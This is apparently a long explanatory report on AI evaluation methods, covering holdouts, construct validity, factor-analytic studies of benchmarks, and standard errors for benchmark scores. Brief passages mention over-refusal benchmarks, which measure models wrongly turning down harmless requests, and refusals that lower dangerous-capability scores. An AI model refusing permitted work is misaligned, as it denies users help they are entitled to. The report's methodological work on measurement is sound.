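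Participants rated a single statement about preregistration and may have been thinking of either kind of test. The statement nearly passed, so a slightly different panel might have accepted it. Registering at least the scoring formula and the items seems well worth doing even for a benchmark, because it takes perhaps an hour.

### Splits and holdouts

The Network treats tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Surprisingly, "data splits and holdouts" did not reach consensus in the survey, most likely because the phrase covers two different precautions.

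Anyone who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score will partly be reporting luck, because some prompts happen to suit those items. Evaluators avoid this by splitting the items, tuning on some and reporting scores on the others. The Network's advice is about this precaution.

"Holdout" can mean items that an evaluator saves for the final run or items that developers never see. The second kind keeps developers from raising a score by training a model on the test. NIST's voluntary programme, AITE, tests models on blind data of this kind. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that testing was due to begin in the summer of 2026 with a small number of datasets, and that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results.

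Either precaution can fail while the other works. The insurer could keep all 200 items secret from developers and still tune its prompt on every one. Or it could split a public benchmark perfectly but test a model that had seen both halves in training. An expert who considers splits essential and secret items impractical would have had trouble giving the pair a single rating.

Some evaluations may not need a split. If the insurer keeps only 60 of its 200 items for the final score, the 95% margin around 74% grows from about 6 percentage points to about 11, counting one answer per item. An evaluator who runs a standard prompt once, without tuning, would get this wider margin with no benefit in return. And if two teams split the same public benchmark differently, their scores no longer cover the same items.

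The Network's advice already allows for the second of these points, since it applies when evaluators adjust their prompts or settings. So the two sources conflict less than they seem to. The survey result isn't evidence that experts approve of tuning on test items. Organisers of a future round could ask separately whether evaluators who tune should do so on items not used for testing, and whether benchmarks should include items hidden from developers. The first statement would probably pass easily.

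### Pilots, outside checks and task summaries

Piloting has a similar problem with wording. The Network recommends small runs before the full one to catch bugs and confirm that scores are roughly in the expected range, which seems uncontroversial. However, the survey combined piloting with "baseline calibration", and a baseline could be human performance, an older model's score or someone else's published result. Testing people is expensive, so participants who took the phrase to mean human performance may have thought it too much to ask of every pilot.

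Comparing a pilot with published scores takes little effort but can introduce a bias. The Network advises evaluators to investigate if their early results differ substantially from the developer's. Suppose the developer reports 85% and the insurer's pilot gives 74%. The insurer looks for bugs, fixes one and gets 82%. If the pilot had given 85%, the insurer might not have looked, even if a bug was inflating the score. Over many evaluations, this habit would pull independent results towards the developers' results. Evaluators can reduce the bias by making the same checks whatever the pilot shows.

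Externally verifiable checks before a run would let someone outside the team confirm, for instance, that the tasks are solvable and that the agent has no access to the solutions. The Network's members agree on quality assurance, but evaluators can do that without outsiders. An outside check takes longer, and the checker may need to see dangerous material or an unreleased model. An easier option is for evaluators to publish a digital fingerprint of the test items and code before the run. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed, but this doesn't show whether the test was good.

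The failure of the last practice, summarizing a test's tasks before use, is the most puzzling, because a short description takes almost no effort to write. Participants may have thought it repeated documentation they had already approved, or worried that people would read the summary instead of the tasks. A benchmark described as "insurance reasoning" might contain only car policies, which would be of little use to a company that insures homes. The Network recommends a more thorough approach, in which evaluators write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, assess that claim against what is known about how its makers built and validated it, and read the items where possible.

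### What to do first when resources are short

Following all this advice would take more time and money than many evaluators have. In February the Network's members left open what to prioritise, and in July the Network did too. It also had no answer on whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice.

According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute, INESIA, proposes that evaluators first establish what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth investigating in depth. Their report should make the limitations clear.

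This could save the insurer a lot of work. Suppose it will buy only a model that is right at least 95% of the time. It tests a model on 40 representative items, and the model gets 30 right. A model that met the standard would do that badly less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the insurer can stop there without writing the other 160 items. If the model had got 38 right, the insurer would need the larger test, because a model whose true accuracy is 90% could easily do as well on 40 items.

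INESIA's advice depends on steps that resemble two of the practices that did not reach consensus in the survey. Saying in advance which results would change a decision is a small form of preregistration, and a light first test is a pilot. These practices may therefore be more useful to evaluators with little money than to well-funded ones, who can afford to run a full test that turns out to be unnecessary.

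Starting with light tests is riskier when evaluators are testing whether a model is dangerous. If they stop whenever a light test finds nothing, they will miss the abilities that are hardest to elicit. They could decide beforehand how much effort a test requires before a negative result counts, and put less effort into tests whose results would not change anyone's decision.

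## Construct validity: whether a test measures what it claims

Evaluators agree that whoever makes a test should define what it measures, but a clear definition doesn't guarantee that the test measures it. Suppose the insurance company's model answers "not covered" whenever a policy extract contains the word "excluded". If most of the extracts with that word do exclude the loss, the model will get many answers right. The test will then have low construct validity, because the 74% score will be poor evidence that the model can apply a policy to a loss, however carefully the insurer defined that ability.

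Construct validity comes from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Its main innovation was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl had both worked on and explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that construct validation is necessary "whenever a test is to be interpreted as a measure of some attribute" that has no operational definition, which is a definition that equates a quality with a measurement. If "hunger" means only the number of hours since the last meal, a clock measures it perfectly. If it means a bodily need for food, a clock isn't enough, because two animals that ate at the same time may have used very different amounts of energy since.

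### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the items cover the whole construct. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the full range of possible items and sample from it systematically. If the insurer sells home, car and travel policies but writes items only about cars, the test lacks content evidence for the claim the insurer wants to make.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing test scores with an outside measure of what the tester cares about. The insurer could give several models the test, then let each handle a few hundred real claims and count how often senior staff overturn its decisions. If the models with higher scores have fewer decisions overturned, the test has predictive validity. When testers collect both measurements at about the same time, psychologists call it concurrent validity.

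The outside measure can be worse than the test, though. People first judged temperature by touch, and they had some trust in the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what they felt. But it also gave far more consistent results, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material, and scientists came to trust it over touch. If the insurer's senior staff often contradict one another, a low correlation between the test and their decisions may be due to their inconsistency.

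The other two kinds of evidence come from comparing tests. Convergent evidence shows that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence shows that it doesn't agree too closely with tests of different abilities. Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they move in perfectly opposite directions.

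Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but hardly at all with the students' social class or career aims. The first two results support the anxiety explanation, and the weak correlations with class and career aims make ambition an unlikely one.

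AI researchers adopted these ideas late. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation, even though benchmark builders make many consequential choices about tasks and scoring.

### From a score to an ability

The usual argument from a score to an ability has two premises:

1. The items fairly sample the tasks that make up the ability.
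2. Nothing other than the ability affects the score much.
3. Therefore, the score shows how much of the ability the model has.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form of the argument from test results to a conclusion as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. They break the inference into steps, which include generalizing from the test items to new items of the same kind, to other benchmarks for the same task, and to the task in general. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the whole argument fails if any of them fails. They advise evaluators to state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against those assumptions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

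GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, is a fairly easy case. Its problem writers worked from varied starting prompts and other people checked the results, so the items are probably a fair sample of grade-school word problems, but they don't represent mathematics as a whole because they need only basic arithmetic. More advanced tests can have gaps too. AIME, an American competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

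The premise that nothing else affects the score is harder to defend, even for GSM8K. A model has to understand the story in each problem, avoid arithmetic slips and give its answer in a form that the marking program accepts. Models have also done much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that anyone who interprets it as a test of "logical reasoning" should be clearer about the connection. The paper suggests letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which a program would then evaluate, so that arithmetic slips don't lower a score meant to measure reasoning.

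"Cyber capability" is much vaguer. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that starts with a *background concept*, the range of things people mean by a term. Before designing a test, researchers then have to choose a *systematised concept*, one precise definition for one purpose. A bank's security team might define cyber capability as the ability to find flaws in the bank's code. A government might define it as the ability to help a criminal group carry out an attack, which includes choosing a target, breaking in, moving between machines and avoiding detection. A test that is valid for the bank's purpose could be nearly useless for the government's.

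Even with the government's definition settled, nobody has a complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Evaluators often use puzzles from security competitions because a program can mark them. But somebody has planted a flaw in each puzzle, so the model starts with the information that one exists, whereas an attacker may spend weeks on software that has no usable flaw.

Factors other than skill can affect a model's score on a cyber test. The score falls if the model refuses to help or its tools crash, and rises if the model has memorized a published solution. Unless evaluators measure these effects, they can't say whether the score is too high or too low. They could still defend a narrower claim, such as "the model found the planted flaw in 30 of these 40 small web applications".

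Evaluators can also claim less by comparing models instead of stating how good each one is. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, shows why this is safer. When researchers collected new photographs by the same procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, the ranking of 16 models on ImageNet was almost the same on other image tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

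A ranking is enough for an insurer that has already decided to buy one of three models. It isn't enough for an insurer that will only buy a model that is right at least 95% of the time, or for a developer that has promised to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. These decisions depend on what the model can do, and the best model on a list may still be wrong too often, or the worst may already be dangerous.

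### What 445 benchmarks report about their validity

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language technology conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. Screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. An expert answered 21 questions about each one, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims.

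About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept (such as "harmlessness") had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a missing or contested definition (21.8% plus 47.8% of 78.2%). A contested definition is much less serious than a missing one, because readers who disagree with it can at least see what the benchmark was meant to measure.

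The benchmarks often sampled their items poorly. About 12% took all their items from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Only 17% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. When a benchmark reuses an old exam for convenience, whether its items are a fair sample depends on whoever wrote the exam, probably for a different purpose.

Nearly half of the articles (46.6%) gave no evidence that their benchmark was valid. The rest didn't necessarily give strong evidence, since the reviewers also counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. Of all the articles, 84% gave neither an estimate of uncertainty nor a statistical test comparing models, so readers couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

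These percentages are less precise than they look. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement across 30 questions, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a question with two options, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. And a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was, so the review is good evidence that authors often neglect validity, but it doesn't show how many benchmarks are invalid.

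Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid. Anyone can follow the advice about errors after the test. Suppose the insurer reads 50 wrong answers. If 30 came from misreading a clause, the test is probably measuring the intended skill, but if 30 came from ignoring the instruction to choose one of three options, it is largely measuring something else. The insurer should also read some correct answers, since a habit like the one with "excluded" can produce those too.

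### Testing validity with correlations

Convergence and discrimination are easy to check together if several tests cover several abilities. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring each ability by more than one method, because every test score reflects both the ability and the method. For example, a student may do well on multiple-choice history questions partly because they are good at multiple choice.

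Suppose a researcher tests 50 models on applying insurance clauses and on arithmetic. Each subject has a multiple-choice test and a free-text test, and an LLM judge grades the free-text tests. The table shows three invented sets of results.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses (choice) and clauses (text) | Ability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic (choice) and arithmetic (text) | Ability | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
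| Clauses (choice) and arithmetic (choice) | Format | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Clauses (text) and arithmetic (text) | Format | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Clauses (choice) and arithmetic (text) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Clauses (text) and arithmetic (choice) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

In set A, tests of the same ability correlate far more strongly than other pairs do, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the tests measure two different abilities. In set B, tests that share a format correlate more strongly than tests that share a subject, so the clause tests probably measure skill at multiple choice, or at pleasing the judge, more than skill with clauses. In set C, all the tests correlate strongly with one another. A researcher who looked only at the two clause tests would see a correlation of 0.85 and call the result a success, but the arithmetic tests predict the clause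 scores almost equally well.

Psychologists have rejected tests for this kind of failure. In the 1930s, R. L. Thorndike studied a test of "social intelligence", which was supposed to differ from ordinary mental ability. In the part of the data that Campbell and Fiske reprint, three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a similar subtest of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

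### The study of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this method to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. They worked out what each benchmark was supposed to measure from its documentation, then gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels, including bias, refusal and privacy. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because the best models barely beat the average ones and four because small differences in answer format had distorted the rankings.

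Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A good result on one refusal benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good result on another. Both benchmarks could still be accurate, since a model might refuse to explain how to make a weapon but agree to write an insult, and each benchmark might test only one of these. "Refusal" would then be too broad a label for either result.

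Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, as in set C of the table. Results from benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with results from those labelled "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another. Summarisation was the only capability whose results were distinct from the rest.

The researchers confirmed this with individual answers, using item response theory. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

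P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted whether they were correct, first giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved this figure by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

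The method can detect a real difference. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

Answer format also had a large effect. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. When the researchers compared only judge-graded benchmarks with all the others, a shared label no longer helped predict agreement. Campbell and Fiske's design requires the same items in several formats, which AI benchmarks rarely offer, so the two effects are hard to separate completely. Benchmark makers could fix this by publishing some items in both multiple-choice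 and free-text versions.

The most worrying result is that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reading without making it less biased.

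Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are broad and that, for some concepts, the parts of a test may not need to agree. The Apgar score, for example, combines five signs of a newborn baby's health that don't have to rise and fall together. A privacy benchmark might reasonably work the same way. The main patterns still held for both the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 from after.

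### Factor analysis

Dozens of benchmarks produce too many correlations to inspect one at a time. Factor analysis is a way to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could account for them. A benchmark's *loading* on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

Suppose one general ability lies behind three benchmarks, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The expected correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so it is 0.72 for the first and second, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third. If the second and third actually correlate at 0.70, one factor can't account for the data, and the analyst may add another that those two share. A researcher then has to propose a name for each factor based on which benchmarks load on it, because the calculation doesn't identify what the factor is.

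Studies of AI benchmarks nearly always find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of programming, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks used for the 90% figure, which shows how much the result can depend on the choice of tests.

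The dominant factor may mostly reflect how big the models are, rather than general intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis does not account for *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same size, but size accounts for 80% of the variation in each score. Across models of all sizes, the two scores will correlate at 0.8, and factor analysis will produce a strong "general ability" factor that is really model size.

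Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws alone. However, size does not explain all of the correlation between tests, which by Zhu's account of the thesis fell only from an average of 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size.

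In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They used *confirmatory* factor analysis, in which researchers specify possible structures beforehand and test how well each one fits. They preferred a structure with one general factor, which was closely related to model size, and a separate factor for each benchmark. They also assigned items to benchmarks at random and found that flexible structures could still fit well. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to which of its items belong together.

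After they adjusted the leaderboard rankings for measurement noise and for differences in who had submitted each model, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A buyer can therefore use a leaderboard like this to shortlist good models, but can't reliably pick the best one from it.

### When two tests of validity disagree

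Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that academic tests don't. The data came from a leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations (models with a particular reasoning-effort setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and reported the two that failed.

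In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They did not under the rule Zhu had chosen, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data of the same size would produce. A second factor scored 0.91, below the 1.57 required. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely followed the models' release dates.

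The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would explain. The economic benchmarks therefore don't form a separate ability by the first test, but the predictive test shows that a single overall score misses some useful information about them.

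The two results are compatible because the structural test detects only fairly large factors, particularly with just 96 configurations, while much smaller patterns can improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specifically about economic work.

The predictive result is also rather fragile, since it appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The other three economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have better tested whether academic benchmarks can replace them. For now, a buyer should probably use the overall score to narrow the choice, then look at the economic benchmarks separately when the leading models are close.

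### Is prediction enough?

Some people would say that a benchmark only has to predict something useful, whatever it measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts how well they will do the job. The psychologist Anne Anastasi went further and called any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation".

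This view works well for a stable, well-recorded task. If the insurer's test has correctly predicted overturned decisions for two years, and neither the policies nor the models change much, the insurer has little need for a theory of policy reasoning. But the correlation may not hold when conditions change. A model that relies on the word "excluded" will do well until the company rewrites its policies in plainer English, and the insurer could not foresee that failure from the old correlation. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counsellors, who have to predict how people will behave in situations that no earlier study covered.

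Developers can also undermine a prediction by training a model to do well at the block test, because the model's score will then rise whether or not it gets better at the job. In some of the most important cases, evaluators have no outcomes to check the prediction against. They can't wait, for example, for a large number of AI-assisted attacks on power grids to find out which cyber benchmark predicted them best. In such cases, they have to argue from what the test measures.

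Philosophers disagree about what such an argument requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three positions. On the causal view, a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. On the inferential view, validity depends on whether the conclusions people draw from the scores are well supported. The nomological view, which Cronbach and Meehl introduced, defines an ability by its expected relations to tasks and to other abilities, and researchers check whether the scores follow that pattern.

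Freiesleben prefers the nomological view for language models. The causal view is too demanding, because researchers examining the inside of models have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing that clearly corresponds to "reasoning". The inferential view offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Checking a large pattern of relations is also easier with models than with people, who get tired and have limited time.

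Checking whether scores match the pattern that researchers expect is a sensible starting point, but the result depends on which pattern they expect. Two teams with different ideas of how reasoning relates to memory could reach opposite verdicts on the same benchmark. When scores don't match the expected pattern, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate their tests. That seems right, as long as researchers don't keep replacing benchmarks until one fits the theory.

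### Methods made for people

Psychologists developed these methods for large groups of separate people, while a study of AI may include only a few dozen models, many of them related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies or combinations of a few base models. If 4,000 entries came from 50 base models, the sample would in some respects be closer to 50 models than to 4,000, and the most copied models would influence the result most.

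Small samples make correlations unreliable. With 19 independent models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation between about −0.46 and 0.46 in 95% of studies. With 53 models, the range is about −0.27 to 0.27. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from 31 families, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. They allowed for this in most of their comparisons by resampling whole families instead of single models. Zhu repeated the main prediction test with one entry for each base model, and the gain hardly changed. These precautions address much of the problem in those two studies, but a correlation from a few models in the same family is very weak evidence.

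Correlations between test scores also reflect developers' training choices, because a set of models isn't a natural population. Suppose every developer trains its models on both mathematics and programming. Scores on the two will rise together, and a researcher may conclude that they depend on one ability. If a new developer then trains a model only on mathematics, the correlation may disappear. Researchers therefore need to repeat these studies as training methods change, whereas psychologists need to repeat theirs much less often.

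Theories of human ability may not fit models either. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities into narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and one general factor. People who reason well usually have good working memory too, but some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben still thinks the theory is the best place to start, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect from it what they would expect from a person. If researchers find that this expectation is wrong, they can change the theory, but they should then warn readers that "reason" no longer has its usual meaning.

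### When one ability drives most scores

If a general ability (or size, or release date) drives most scores, tests of different abilities will correlate even when each is accurate. Height and arm length, for example, correlate strongly across children of different ages because both increase with age, even when both are measured accurately. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may therefore fail to separate only because current models improve at both together. Desai and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest removing the general factor before comparing benchmarks, much as one would adjust the children's measurements for age.

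The adjustment can change what researchers conclude, but it can't show that a benchmark measures something separate. If two tests have ranked every model alike so far, anyone who claims they measure different things needs evidence beyond those rankings. Researchers could look for it by training one copy of a model on extra facts and another on extra logic problems, then checking whether each copy improves mainly on the benchmark for what it was trained on. Such evidence would also answer the objection that correlations don't establish causes.

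For safety benchmarks, a strong link with general ability is a more practical problem. If scores on a bias benchmark improve whenever models get better at reading, developers will report progress on bias with every new release, even if they have done nothing to reduce it. They could prevent this misunderstanding by also publishing the score expected from the model's general ability alone.

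## Uncertainty: how far a score can be trusted

A model that scores 80% on a benchmark might score 78% on a second run and 76% on a different set of equally suitable questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluators agree that they should report this uncertainty but disagree on how to calculate it. The usual measure is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far chance typically moves a score from its true value. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

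The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "true value." *Benchmark accuracy* is how often the model would answer the benchmark's particular items correctly over many runs. *Generalized accuracy* is how often it would answer correctly across all potential items like them.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the test items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. The insurance company from the earlier sections needs generalized accuracy, because its customers' claims will differ from the 200 in its test.

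### Why each needs its own formula

Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model always answers 60% of the items correctly and gets the other 40% right half the time, so its average score is 80%. Its score can vary for two reasons:

- The model's answers vary from run to run. An item that the model gets right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 for the items it always gets right and 0.25 for the others. The average within-item variance, W, is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.
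- The items differ in difficulty, so another sample would contain more or fewer hard ones. The variance between items, B, is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.06.

With n items and K runs of each, the standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ nK)

Generalized accuracy: √((B + W ÷ K) ÷ n)

The formula for generalized accuracy comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and Wang divides the variance the same way. The table shows the results for the example.

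| Runs of each item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 points |

More runs can't replace more items, because increasing K reduces only W. Repeating the test gives a more precise measure of how the model does on these 198 items, but it doesn't show how hard the next item will be. Ten runs produce 1,980 answers and a standard error of 1.9 points for generalized accuracy. Collecting one answer to each of 1,980 different items would instead give a standard error of 0.9 points.

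Evaluators both understate and overstate uncertainty. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on variation between runs, which Wang calls incorrect. By Keller and colleagues' distinction, such intervals could be right for benchmark accuracy, and the mistake would be to apply them to similar tasks as well. The opposite mistake is to divide the standard deviation of the items' scores by √n and use the result as the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows that this makes the interval too wide. In the example with ten runs, it would give 1.9 points instead of 0.7.

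A single run is enough to estimate the standard error of generalized accuracy, because B + W is the variance of the scores. But one run isn't enough to separate W from B, so estimating the standard error of benchmark accuracy requires running at least some items more than once.

### When answers are not independent

The insurer has 1,000 answers, five to each of 200 items, but it learns much less from five answers to one item than from answers to five different items. If it averages the five answers to each item and uses the variation among the 200 averages, the standard error of its 74% score is 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 79%. If it instead treats all 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval runs from about 71% to 77%, which is too narrow.

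Items can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for this by adding a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. In one set of results from Anthropic's models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

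Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a score steadier. Suppose that at temperature zero the model in the 198-item example always gives the same answer to each question, and that half of its uncertain items become always right and the other half always wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The standard error for generalized accuracy is then 2.8 points no matter how many times the evaluator runs the test, whereas ten runs at the original temperature would have reduced it to 1.9. Wang also found that on CRUXEval, a programming benchmark, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, although its two parts changed.

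Even a correctly calculated standard error leaves out some sources of error. Miller's formula treats the items as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but few benchmark makers sample their items at random. If all the insurer's items concern cars, its 2.5 points apply only to claims about cars. The formulas also treat the prompt and the grader as fixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing studied such hidden sources of error and found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

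### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also propose a more ambitious method, the *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). This is a statistical model of the test results. It extends the formula from item response theory in the previous section, with its ability θ and difficulty b. A simple version works like this:

1. For each AI model and item, count the correct answers in K runs. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin, with a probability p of success on each run.
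2. Assume that ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − b. The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, so the formula never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.
3. Assume that the items' difficulties come from a bell curve with a mean of zero, and estimate its width from the data. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats difficulties as random draws.
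4. Find the abilities and the width that best account for all the answers.
5. To get generalized accuracy, average the chance of success over the whole bell curve.

An AI model with an ability of 1.5 would have an 82% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty, 97% for an easy item (b = −2) and 38% for a hard one (b = 2). Its generalized accuracy is lower than 82%, because hard items lower its chance more than easy items raise it.

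NIST tested the method with 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The GLMM gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages, often with narrower intervals. It also estimated how hard each item was. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly difficult for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged how hard their questions were.

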